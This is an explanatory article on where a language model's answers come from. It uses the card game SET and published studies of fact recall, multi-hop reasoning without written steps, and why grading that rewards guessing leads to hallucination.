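# What a language model knows from its weights: hallucinated, fixed and copied answers, and how to test for stored knowledge

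## Where an answer can come from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The information in an assistant's answer may come from the model's training or from the text the user has just typed. If it comes from neither, the answer is a guess. Readers can rarely tell which from the wording, because the prose is equally fluent in every case. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

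### Weights, tokens and prompts

The model itself is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units that multiply numbers by weights and add up the results. Training adjusts these weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, compare the first stage of training to a guessing game in which the network predicts the next word of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more probable. This is repeated for billions of words. A network that gets better at continuing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has learned a fact about Virginia Woolf. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, favour the kind of response that people prefer, and reason through problems with checkable answers.

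After training, the weights stay fixed while the model answers. The information they hold is the model's stored knowledge. Many papers call it parametric knowledge, because "parameters" is the technical name for the numbers set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) contrasts parametric knowledge with contextual knowledge, which is supplied with the question, and notes that the two can conflict.

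Models work in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word; in English most tokens are whole words, while Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. For every token in its vocabulary, the network computes a score for how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

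Here u(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is the temperature, a setting that is normally near 1. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

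The program still has to pick one. If it always takes the most probable token, the same prompt produces the same text every time. More often it samples, drawing a token at random with each token's chance equal to its probability. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. At 0.5 the chance of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. So a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, even though its weights haven't changed. If "green" has a probability of 0.6 as the answer, about four runs in ten will produce something else, and a tester who asks only once can't tell how often the model gives each answer.

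The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. It usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer has written and the user does not see, followed by any earlier conversation and the question. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The program splits the prompt into tokens and runs them through the network, which gives "Charles" a high probability. The program picks that token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, and "Darwin" is now the likely next token. This repeats until the model generates a token that marks the end of the response.

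A prompt may also contain worked examples, which are questions with full answers for the model to follow. A prompt with several examples is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. Nothing in the prompt changes the weights, so if a user explains the rules of a new game in one conversation, the model won't have that explanation in the next unless someone supplies it again.

Jurafsky and Martin ask readers to treat words like "learn" and "forget" as shorthand when applied to a model. The same goes for "know" and "guess".

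### Direct answers and reasoning steps

A direct answer is one that the model gives without writing out any reasoning first. Alternatively, the model can write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought or thinking, before it answers. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, an online lecture from RLHF Book, illustrates the difference with the sum of the prime numbers below 20. The lecture's "direct" reply lists the eight primes and then gives their sum, 77, whereas a reasoning model produces a separate stretch of thinking before it replies. Strictly speaking, the list of primes is also working, so a direct answer in the narrow sense would be only the number 77.

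The difference matters because of the loop described above, in which each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can read that result back, just as it reads the prompt. Without written steps, it has to do any intermediate work in the numbers it computes between reading the question and producing the first token of the answer. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude, describes the restriction as "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through".

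A model can also write out stored knowledge in the steps before its answer. For example, it may begin by writing out the rules of a game, which are then in its context as if the user had typed them in.

Testers who want a model to answer without thinking first cannot assume that it does. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to think first, so it may answer a simple factual question immediately but think before answering a mathematics problem in the same conversation. Whether testers can switch thinking off depends on the model. An Anthropic help page lists Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5 as models that allow it, except at the two highest effort settings. Sonnet 5.5 returns an error if asked to disable thinking altogether, but it has a separate setting that stops it from thinking before it answers.

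### The card game SET

Card games are good for studying where a model's answers come from, because a tester can withhold, rename or change the rules and still check every answer. The running example here is SET. In 1974 its inventor, the population geneticist Marsha Falco, was investigating whether German Shepherds inherit epilepsy. According to Do in *The Joy of SET*, she drew coloured symbols on file cards to stand for blocks of data, and noticed that the cards would make a game.

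Each card in the deck has four attributes, and each attribute has three possible values:

- number: one, two or three symbols
- shape: oval, squiggle or diamond
- colour: red, green or purple
- shading: empty, striped or solid

Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 cards. Three cards form a SET when, for each attribute, the three values are either all the same or all different. *SET! From Groups to Games* (Khesin and Khovanova, 2025) gives the example of one red striped squiggle, two red striped ovals and three red striped diamonds. The numbers and shapes all differ, and the colour and shading are all the same. If one of the cards were solid instead of striped, the shading alone would stop them from forming a SET.

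The rule has a compact arithmetic form. Number the three values of an attribute 0, 1 and 2, and calculate modulo 3, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Let a, b and c be the values on the three cards. They are all the same or all different exactly when a + b + c leaves a remainder of 0. To see why, note that three equal values add up to 0, 3 or 6, and three different ones to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, all of them multiples of 3. If exactly two values are equal, the sum is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and none of those is. Solving for the third card gives

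c = −(a + b) mod 3

Take colour, with red as 0, green as 1 and purple as 2. If one card is red and another purple, a + b = 2, and −2 mod 3 is 1, since −2 + 3 = 1. The third card has to be green. If both cards are purple, a + b = 4, and −4 mod 3 is 2, so the third is purple as well. The formula covers all nine cases:

| First card | Second card red | Second card green | Second card purple |
|---|---|---|---|
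| Red | red | purple | green |
| Green | purple | green | red |
| Purple | green | red | purple |

The colours can be numbered in any order because, as Khesin and Khovanova show, relabelling keeps three different values different and three equal values equal. The formula gives exactly one value per attribute, so any two cards have exactly one third card that completes them. A tester can therefore generate as many questions as needed, each with a single right answer.

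### Four routes to "green"

Suppose a tester asks a model about the card game SET: if one card is red and another is purple, what colour must the third be? The model correctly answers "green".

One possibility is recall. Rule sheets, encyclopedia entries and mathematics articles describe SET, so its rules were probably in the training text, and the weights may now hold them. The weights may also hold something much narrower, such as that the words red, green and purple tend to occur together in writing about the game.

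But if the tester had typed the rule above the question, a model whose training text never mentioned SET could give the same reply by applying that rule.

An answer can also come from a worked example in the prompt. If the tester has included a solved case that ends in "green", the model can be right just by copying that word. The copying becomes apparent only when the next question is about two red cards and the model says "green" again. The model may instead infer the general rule from worked examples, which is closer to reading a rule from the prompt than to copying.

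Finally, "green" may be a plausible guess. A model that picks at random among the three colours will be right a third of the time, and many guesses are better than random. Green is the only one of the three that the question doesn't mention, and naming the missing colour is a natural way to continue a puzzle like this, whatever the game.

The same ambiguity affects ordinary factual questions. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes correctly with "Sweden". The weights may store Lindgren's birthplace, or the model may be inferring it from her name, since people with Swedish-sounding names are often born in Sweden. Saynova and colleagues distinguish such rules of thumb from guesswork, in which the model gives an answer of the right type but is uncertain of it. For SET, both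 count as guessing, although the rule of thumb will score much better.

The model uses its weights in all four routes. Even when it reads the rule from the prompt, it depends on them for its English, the meaning of "different" and the fact that purple is a colour. The routes differ in where the part specific to SET comes from.

### What a correct reply would prove

A correct reply is stronger evidence of stored knowledge when the model would have been less likely to give it without that knowledge. If the prompt contained the rule, a competent model would probably say "green" whether or not it had encountered the game before. The reply would show that the model can apply a rule, or at least that it guessed well, but not whether its weights store anything about the game.

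If the prompt contained neither the rule nor any examples, a correct reply is stronger evidence that the model has the rule stored, because the model could not have read the answer or copied it. It either recalled the answer or guessed. Suppose a model that has the rule stored is right nearly every time, and a model that guesses blindly is right one time in three. A single correct reply is then only weak evidence, because it is about three times as likely from the model that has the rule as from the one that guesses. Six correct replies in a row are much stronger evidence, because blind guessing would produce them only once in 729 attempts.

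Repeated questions are less effective at exposing a model that guesses by a habit that is often right. A model that always names a colour missing from the question will be right in six of the nine cases in the table, those in which the two cards differ in colour. A tester who asked only about such pairs would see a perfect score and could easily conclude that the model knew the rule. A single question about two purple cards would expose the habit. Asking for the whole card also helps, because the model then has to get all four attributes right, and a blind guess among the 79 remaining cards will almost never be correct.

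But a model that repeats the value when two cards match and gives the third value when they differ will never make a mistake, because that is the rule of SET. We can't tell from its answers alone whether it learned to do this from texts about SET or from a general sense of how such puzzles work.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, since a model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked plainly. Some researchers therefore also examine the network's internal activity, using small classifiers called probes. Whatever the method, researchers need to establish when stored content reaches the output and how to show that it was stored.

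## Answering without reasoning steps

When a model answers directly, it has to retrieve any stored knowledge while it processes the prompt. This usually works for a single well-known fact. It fails more often for rare facts, and for questions where the model has to use one stored fact to find another.

### How the network retrieves a single fact

Most language models are transformers, neural networks with a stack of layers. The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long, and each layer revises these vectors. Within a layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. A feed-forward network, which many papers call an MLP, then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the network uses the last token's vector to compute a score for each possible next token. Researchers call one run through all the layers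 a forward pass.

In the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the vector for the last piece of her name holds fairly little about Lindgren when it enters the first layer. In the early and middle layers, attention adds the rest of the name, and the feed-forward networks add information that the weights associate with it, such as her nationality and profession. Papers call this enrichment. In later layers, attention carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of "Sweden". The words "was born in" determine which part is relevant. After "Astrid Lindgren worked as a", the same enriched vector would yield a profession.

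Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found signs of enrichment in five language models. They used probes to read facts about people from the vector at the last token of each name. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first, the probes scored 0.44 at the bottom of the stack and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually between half and four fifths of the way up. The probe results show where the information is, but they don't prove that the model uses it there.

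The same researchers worked out how one vector could hold many facts. In their mathematical model, a subject's vector is a sum of parts, one for each relation (birthplace, profession and so on), and a small feed-forward network picks out the part needed to answer the question. With N subjects and R relations, the vector needs a length proportional to R log N, so going from a thousand subjects to a million only doubles the length.

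Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether training leads to such an arrangement, and it did. They then froze the feed-forward network and wrote a new set of random facts into the subject vectors. The network answered many questions about the new facts without any retraining, so the feed-forward network had learned a general way to select an attribute, while the facts themselves were in the vectors. When the vectors were too short for all the facts, 78 to 84% of the networks' errors had the right subject but the wrong relation, as if a model gave Lindgren's profession when asked for her birthplace. It is not yet known whether large models make errors in the same way.

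### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model has a fact in its weights but fails to produce it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking a subject to an object that appears later in the text. One such fact is that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play its first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the subject ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

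Each fact came with ten questions. The researchers put them to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without reasoning steps, and collected eight answers to each question. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. Two definitions rest on these passes:

- A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that restore the original context. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia passage, which stops just before the object. In the other, a question replaces the last sentence of the passage. Reasoning is off in both, so that the model can't easily work out the answer from other facts.
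- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four ordinary questions about it, two direct and two reverse, without the passage.

By this standard, a model has encoded the rule of SET if it can complete the sentence that states the rule in an encyclopedia article. To know the rule, the model would have to answer every ordinary question about it.

The two definitions, applied with and without reasoning, give five profiles:

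| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

The remaining combination, a fact that a model knows directly but has not encoded, made up less than 0.5% of cases. Calderon and colleagues attributed these cases to noise or grading errors.

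Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning steps they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26 to 34% according to its results section. Even with reasoning, they failed to recall 11 to 12%. Larger models mainly encoded more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but the share encoded but not directly recalled rose, peaking at 40%.

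Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since passing at least one of two questions is easier than passing all of four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would count as having encoded 99% of the facts but as knowing only 66%, even though every question was equally hard for it.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. They may well be right, but here too, requiring four passes magnifies small differences. If the questions were independent, pass rates of 89% and 96% on single questions would produce almost exactly this recall gap.

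The results for reverse questions are harder to explain in this way, because each direction had the same number of questions. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reverse. Earlier research called this the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't get from B back to A. When Calderon and colleagues asked the questions in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four. A model may therefore pick Oasis from a list but fail to name the band without one. The wording of the questions, by contrast, made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons.

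In models trained to reason, reasoning steps recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the model failed to recall without them, but at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The steps helped most where recall without them was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, while GPT-5 gained 19 on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

A wrong direct answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights, at least for a strong model and the kind of fact found in Wikipedia. It may be stronger evidence for the rules of an obscure card game, which may have appeared only a few times in the model's training data, or never.

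### Why writing helps when there is nothing to work out

The Oasis question involves one fact and no calculation, so it isn't obvious why reasoning steps should make a difference. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied the cause using three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They tested the models on 1,000 short factual questions from each of two benchmarks, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

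The researchers drew 100 answers per question and checked whether any was right. Reasoning helped even with this many attempts, and its advantage often grew with the number of attempts. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk, since the model would eventually have given those answers without it. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought up answers that the model would hardly ever have given directly.

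The researchers then tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, the model's accuracy was 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 0.206 with reasoning off, and 0.554 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.457. A single "Let me think." in the same mode helped less than the long filler, so the gain evidently came at least partly from the amount of text.

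One of their questions asks what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, with long filler, but was wrong again with the single phrase.

Meaningless text helps because each additional token has its own vector, which passes through all the layers and can draw on the question through attention, so the network does more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined. In a standard transformer, filler also can't feed an intermediate result back into the first layer as new input, as writing the result out does.

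When direct answers are compared and only one prompt has long instructions after the question, the models may differ in how much computation they can do before answering, even though neither writes out any reasoning steps.

Filler never worked as well as real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must have helped too. The traces rarely contained step-by-step derivations, but they often mentioned related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length.

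Asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning first, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order. Given that list without the statement about the tenth king, the model correctly answered Birendra. When filler replaced the list, it named the seventh king.

But the facts a model recalls for itself may be false. For each question, the researchers collected 100 reasoning traces and had a model with web search check every fact in them. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

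Hard questions could produce both false facts and false answers, so these percentages don't show that one causes the other. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces within each question. They kept only questions with at least ten clean and ten hallucinated traces, and left out those that the model always or never answered correctly. For each question they plotted the share of correct answers after clean traces on the horizontal axis and the share after hallucinated traces on the vertical axis. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, compared with the slope of 1 expected if false facts made no difference.

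The gap therefore persists when the question stays the same, but it looks much smaller than in the raw figures. Question difficulty probably accounts for much of the drop from 71.1% to 32.2%. The comparison within questions is also only a correlation, because no one inserted false facts to test their effect. A run that has already gone wrong might produce a false fact and a false answer without one causing the other. The check still has some practical use, since keeping only traces whose stated facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

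### When one fact leads to another

To answer "What was the profession of the woman who invented SET?" from stored knowledge, a model has to recall that Marsha Falco invented SET and that Falco was a population geneticist. Each of these links is called a hop, and Falco, who connects the two facts, is called the bridge entity.

If the model can write "Marsha Falco" first, it then only has to recall one fact about her. To answer directly, it has to do both lookups in the same forward pass, and in the right order. Suppose the weights that link SET to Falco are in layer 20, and those that link Falco to her profession are in layer 10. By the time the model has retrieved Falco, the forward pass is already past layer 10, where the second lookup would have to happen.

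Ravfogel and colleagues calculated what such chains require in their mathematical model. They describe two designs for direct answers. Every layer can contain a lookup table of all the facts, or each subject's vector can already contain every answer reachable by a chain from that subject. The table below shows how the requirements grow with the number of links, k, leaving out constant factors. Its last column gives the values for a million subjects, ten relations and three links.

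| Design | Layers | Vector length | Feed-forward width | Width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, lookup table | k | k + log N + log R | N × R | 10,000,000 |
| Direct answer, chains in the vector | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N | about 20,000 |
| Intermediate answers written out | 1 | R log N + k | R log N | about 200 |

The power of k comes from each link multiplying the number of possible routes. With ten relations, a chain of three links can take 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 routes from the same subject, and the vector has to account for all of them. Writing out the intermediate answers removes this requirement, because the network then only has to handle the next link.

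Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that a network that answers directly and without error needs either long vectors or a lot of information in the rest of its weights. The proof assumes that the facts have no pattern, but real facts have many, so a real model may need less.

The SET question from the previous section is also a kind of chain if the prompt names the game without stating its rule. The model has to recall the rule from the game's name, then apply it to a red card and a purple one. It could have the rule in its weights and still fail to combine the two steps.

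### What models manage on chained questions

Articles about SET often mention that its inventor was a geneticist. A model may therefore associate the game directly with the profession and give the right answer without retrieving the inventor, Falco. Most questions about real facts have some risk of such shortcuts.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided them by inventing the facts. They further trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on facts linking trios of names, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training also included questions that combined two facts, to teach the models the task, but the researchers held these questions back for 243 of the trios. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they could usually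 say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance.

The order in which the layers store the two facts does not seem to explain the failure. If order were the only problem and each fact ended up in a random layer, accuracy would be around 50%, because the facts would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 in stages so that the marriages went into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above them, but the model still failed.

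Llama 3 did have some success without reasoning steps when both facts needed for an answer appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when only one of them was invented. After learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, it correctly named the language's real creator or release year about 20% of the time, although it could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. No shortcut could connect an invented person to a real programmer, so the models must be able to make the connection internally, though unreliably.

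Balesni and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is how the network represents the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, but the next lookup takes "Hay" as an input, and the two representations may not match.

Evidence from much smaller networks fits this idea. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts. The network found the bridge entity by layer 5. It could complete a new chain if the second fact had ended another chain in training, but it always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own. For single facts, the lower layers did all the retrieval, and the upper layers learned only to turn a finished answer into output.

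Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the network in effect ran through the same layers twice. This design, called a looped transformer, solved the chains that had failed before, presumably because the second run could use the lookup abilities of the first. The explanation assumes that a network resolves the links one after another, from lower layers to higher ones, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models do so.

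Larger models do better with facts from their original training. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-link questions and 34% of three-link questions without reasoning steps. A typical two-link question asked who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus an element's atomic number. With four links, every model in the comparison was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so the test counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

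Even when the facts are in the prompt, joining them can be hard for a small model. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion or more tokens of text and tested them without training them to follow instructions. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then introduced three more people and paired each of them with someone from the first group who shared their birth year. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and most of the models did hardly better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the prompt stated the year outright, without unrelated text, every model was right at least 99% of the time.

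### Why the results differ so much

These scores range from chance to 60%, and they don't all estimate the same ability. Much of the difference comes from whether the facts are in the model's weights or in the prompt. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ImplicitHop* with the same kind of question throughout, using chains of real facts such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. In one condition the facts were only in the weights, and the researchers used a chain only if the model could answer each of its links separately. In another the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains, so the model could not rely on stored knowledge.

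With reasoning off, the open-weight models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron always combined two facts correctly when the prompt supplied them, but only 37 to 64% of the time from memory. When questions required three facts, the models still answered at least 94% correctly from the prompt. When questions required four or more, they answered at most 12% correctly from memory. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, the models could use both the prompt and memory, and they answered 36 to 71% of six-fact questions correctly. With either source alone, no model answered more than 29% of those questions correctly.

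But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough, as Allen-Zhu's small models show. Scale and training surely explain some of that, since DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron are far larger. The form of the task matters too. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. Each link in a chain of facts leads to one answer, whereas a point in the network has about three neighbours on average, and the model has to rule out any candidate that is also a direct neighbour of the starting point.

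Results for facts in the weights depend on how the model learned those facts. Invented facts rule out shortcuts, but a model that learns them in brief extra training may store them differently from facts it has seen in thousands of documents. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial set-up can hide an ability the model has, and that real facts can make it seem to have one it lacks. Detkov and colleagues removed many shortcuts by dropping any chain in which Wikidata directly links two non-neighbouring entities, but this can't rule out that a model read the combined fact in training.

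Accuracy also depends heavily on which facts the questions use. On two-link questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known.

Finally, studies differ in what they count as a direct answer. Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 60% and 34% came from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added as filler after each question. Without the filler, it scored 46% and 18%. The model wrote nothing before its answer in either case, so both pairs of scores can count as direct-answer results, but studies that used different prompts could seem to contradict each other.

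The date of a study also matters, because this ability is improving. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. That time has doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so the trend reflects memory as well as reasoning.

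OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra appears to be well above the trend. One question started from the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name. The model had to count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra gave the right element directly in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30%. When the question instead described Belgrade as the last capital along the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When the model also had to work out the river from Einstein's birthplace, Astra was right only 20% of the time. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which may help explain its lead, because a second pass through the same layers gives the network another chance to look up a fact that depends on one it retrieved in the first pass.

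## Why a gap in knowledge becomes a hallucinated answer

When a model can't retrieve a fact, it still has to produce a next token. It outputs "I don't know" only if that reply is more probable than a specific answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. They were valid dates in the requested format, which is easy to learn from text. But birthdays follow no pattern from person to person, so a model can't infer one that was missing from its training data.

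### Errors that come from imitating text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to give each piece of text the probability it has in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that this goal leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. They compare generating statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The judging test takes half its statements from real text and half at random from the plausible false ones. Any language model can serve as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The two tasks are then related by

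err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, err_iiv is the model's error rate when classifying statements as valid or not ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their share of real text.

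The factor of 2 comes from how much each mistake counts in judging and in generation. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test. The mistake therefore counts at least twice as much in generation. If the model wrongly rejects true statements, the argument relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as they have in real text. The true ones can't take up much of that total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones.

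If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It is then wrong about half the time when judging whether a given date is correct, and almost always wrong when naming a date itself.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change. A network that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors but predicts text very badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that answers from a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic and writes "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

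A method that goes back to Alan Turing can be used to estimate how many facts a model has missed. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about a fifth of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated model names dates for such people as often as real text does, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many it never saw.

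The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training statements, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question. With sr at 0.2, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound is 7.7% for a million training statements and 18.9% for a billion. The round figure of 20% therefore needs a lot of data.

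The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, that later questions come from the same source as the training text, and that the answers follow no pattern. Errors in the training text would raise the real rate, while patterns, like the one between Astrid Lindgren's name and her country of birth, would lower it. The theorem extends a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which *Innovation* (2026) notes defines truth narrowly. In that framework a fact is whatever the source of the training text contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

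The bound also doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. National capitals appear so often in training text that sr is 0, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Among card games, the bound is more relevant to one with a single rule sheet online, which is like a birthday given in a single obituary, than to SET, whose rule many texts repeat.

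### Why grading favours a guess

Later stages of training reduce hallucination but don't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

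On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Its newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the other 63.2%. O4-mini is better by accuracy, but if each correct answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8.

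As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and stating this rule in the prompt. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 50% confident can expect 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should decline to answer. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) The table below gives the expected score for three levels of confidence, the lowest of which is that of a blind guess at a colour in SET.

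| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Confidence 1/3 | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.67 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.67 | −4 | 0 |

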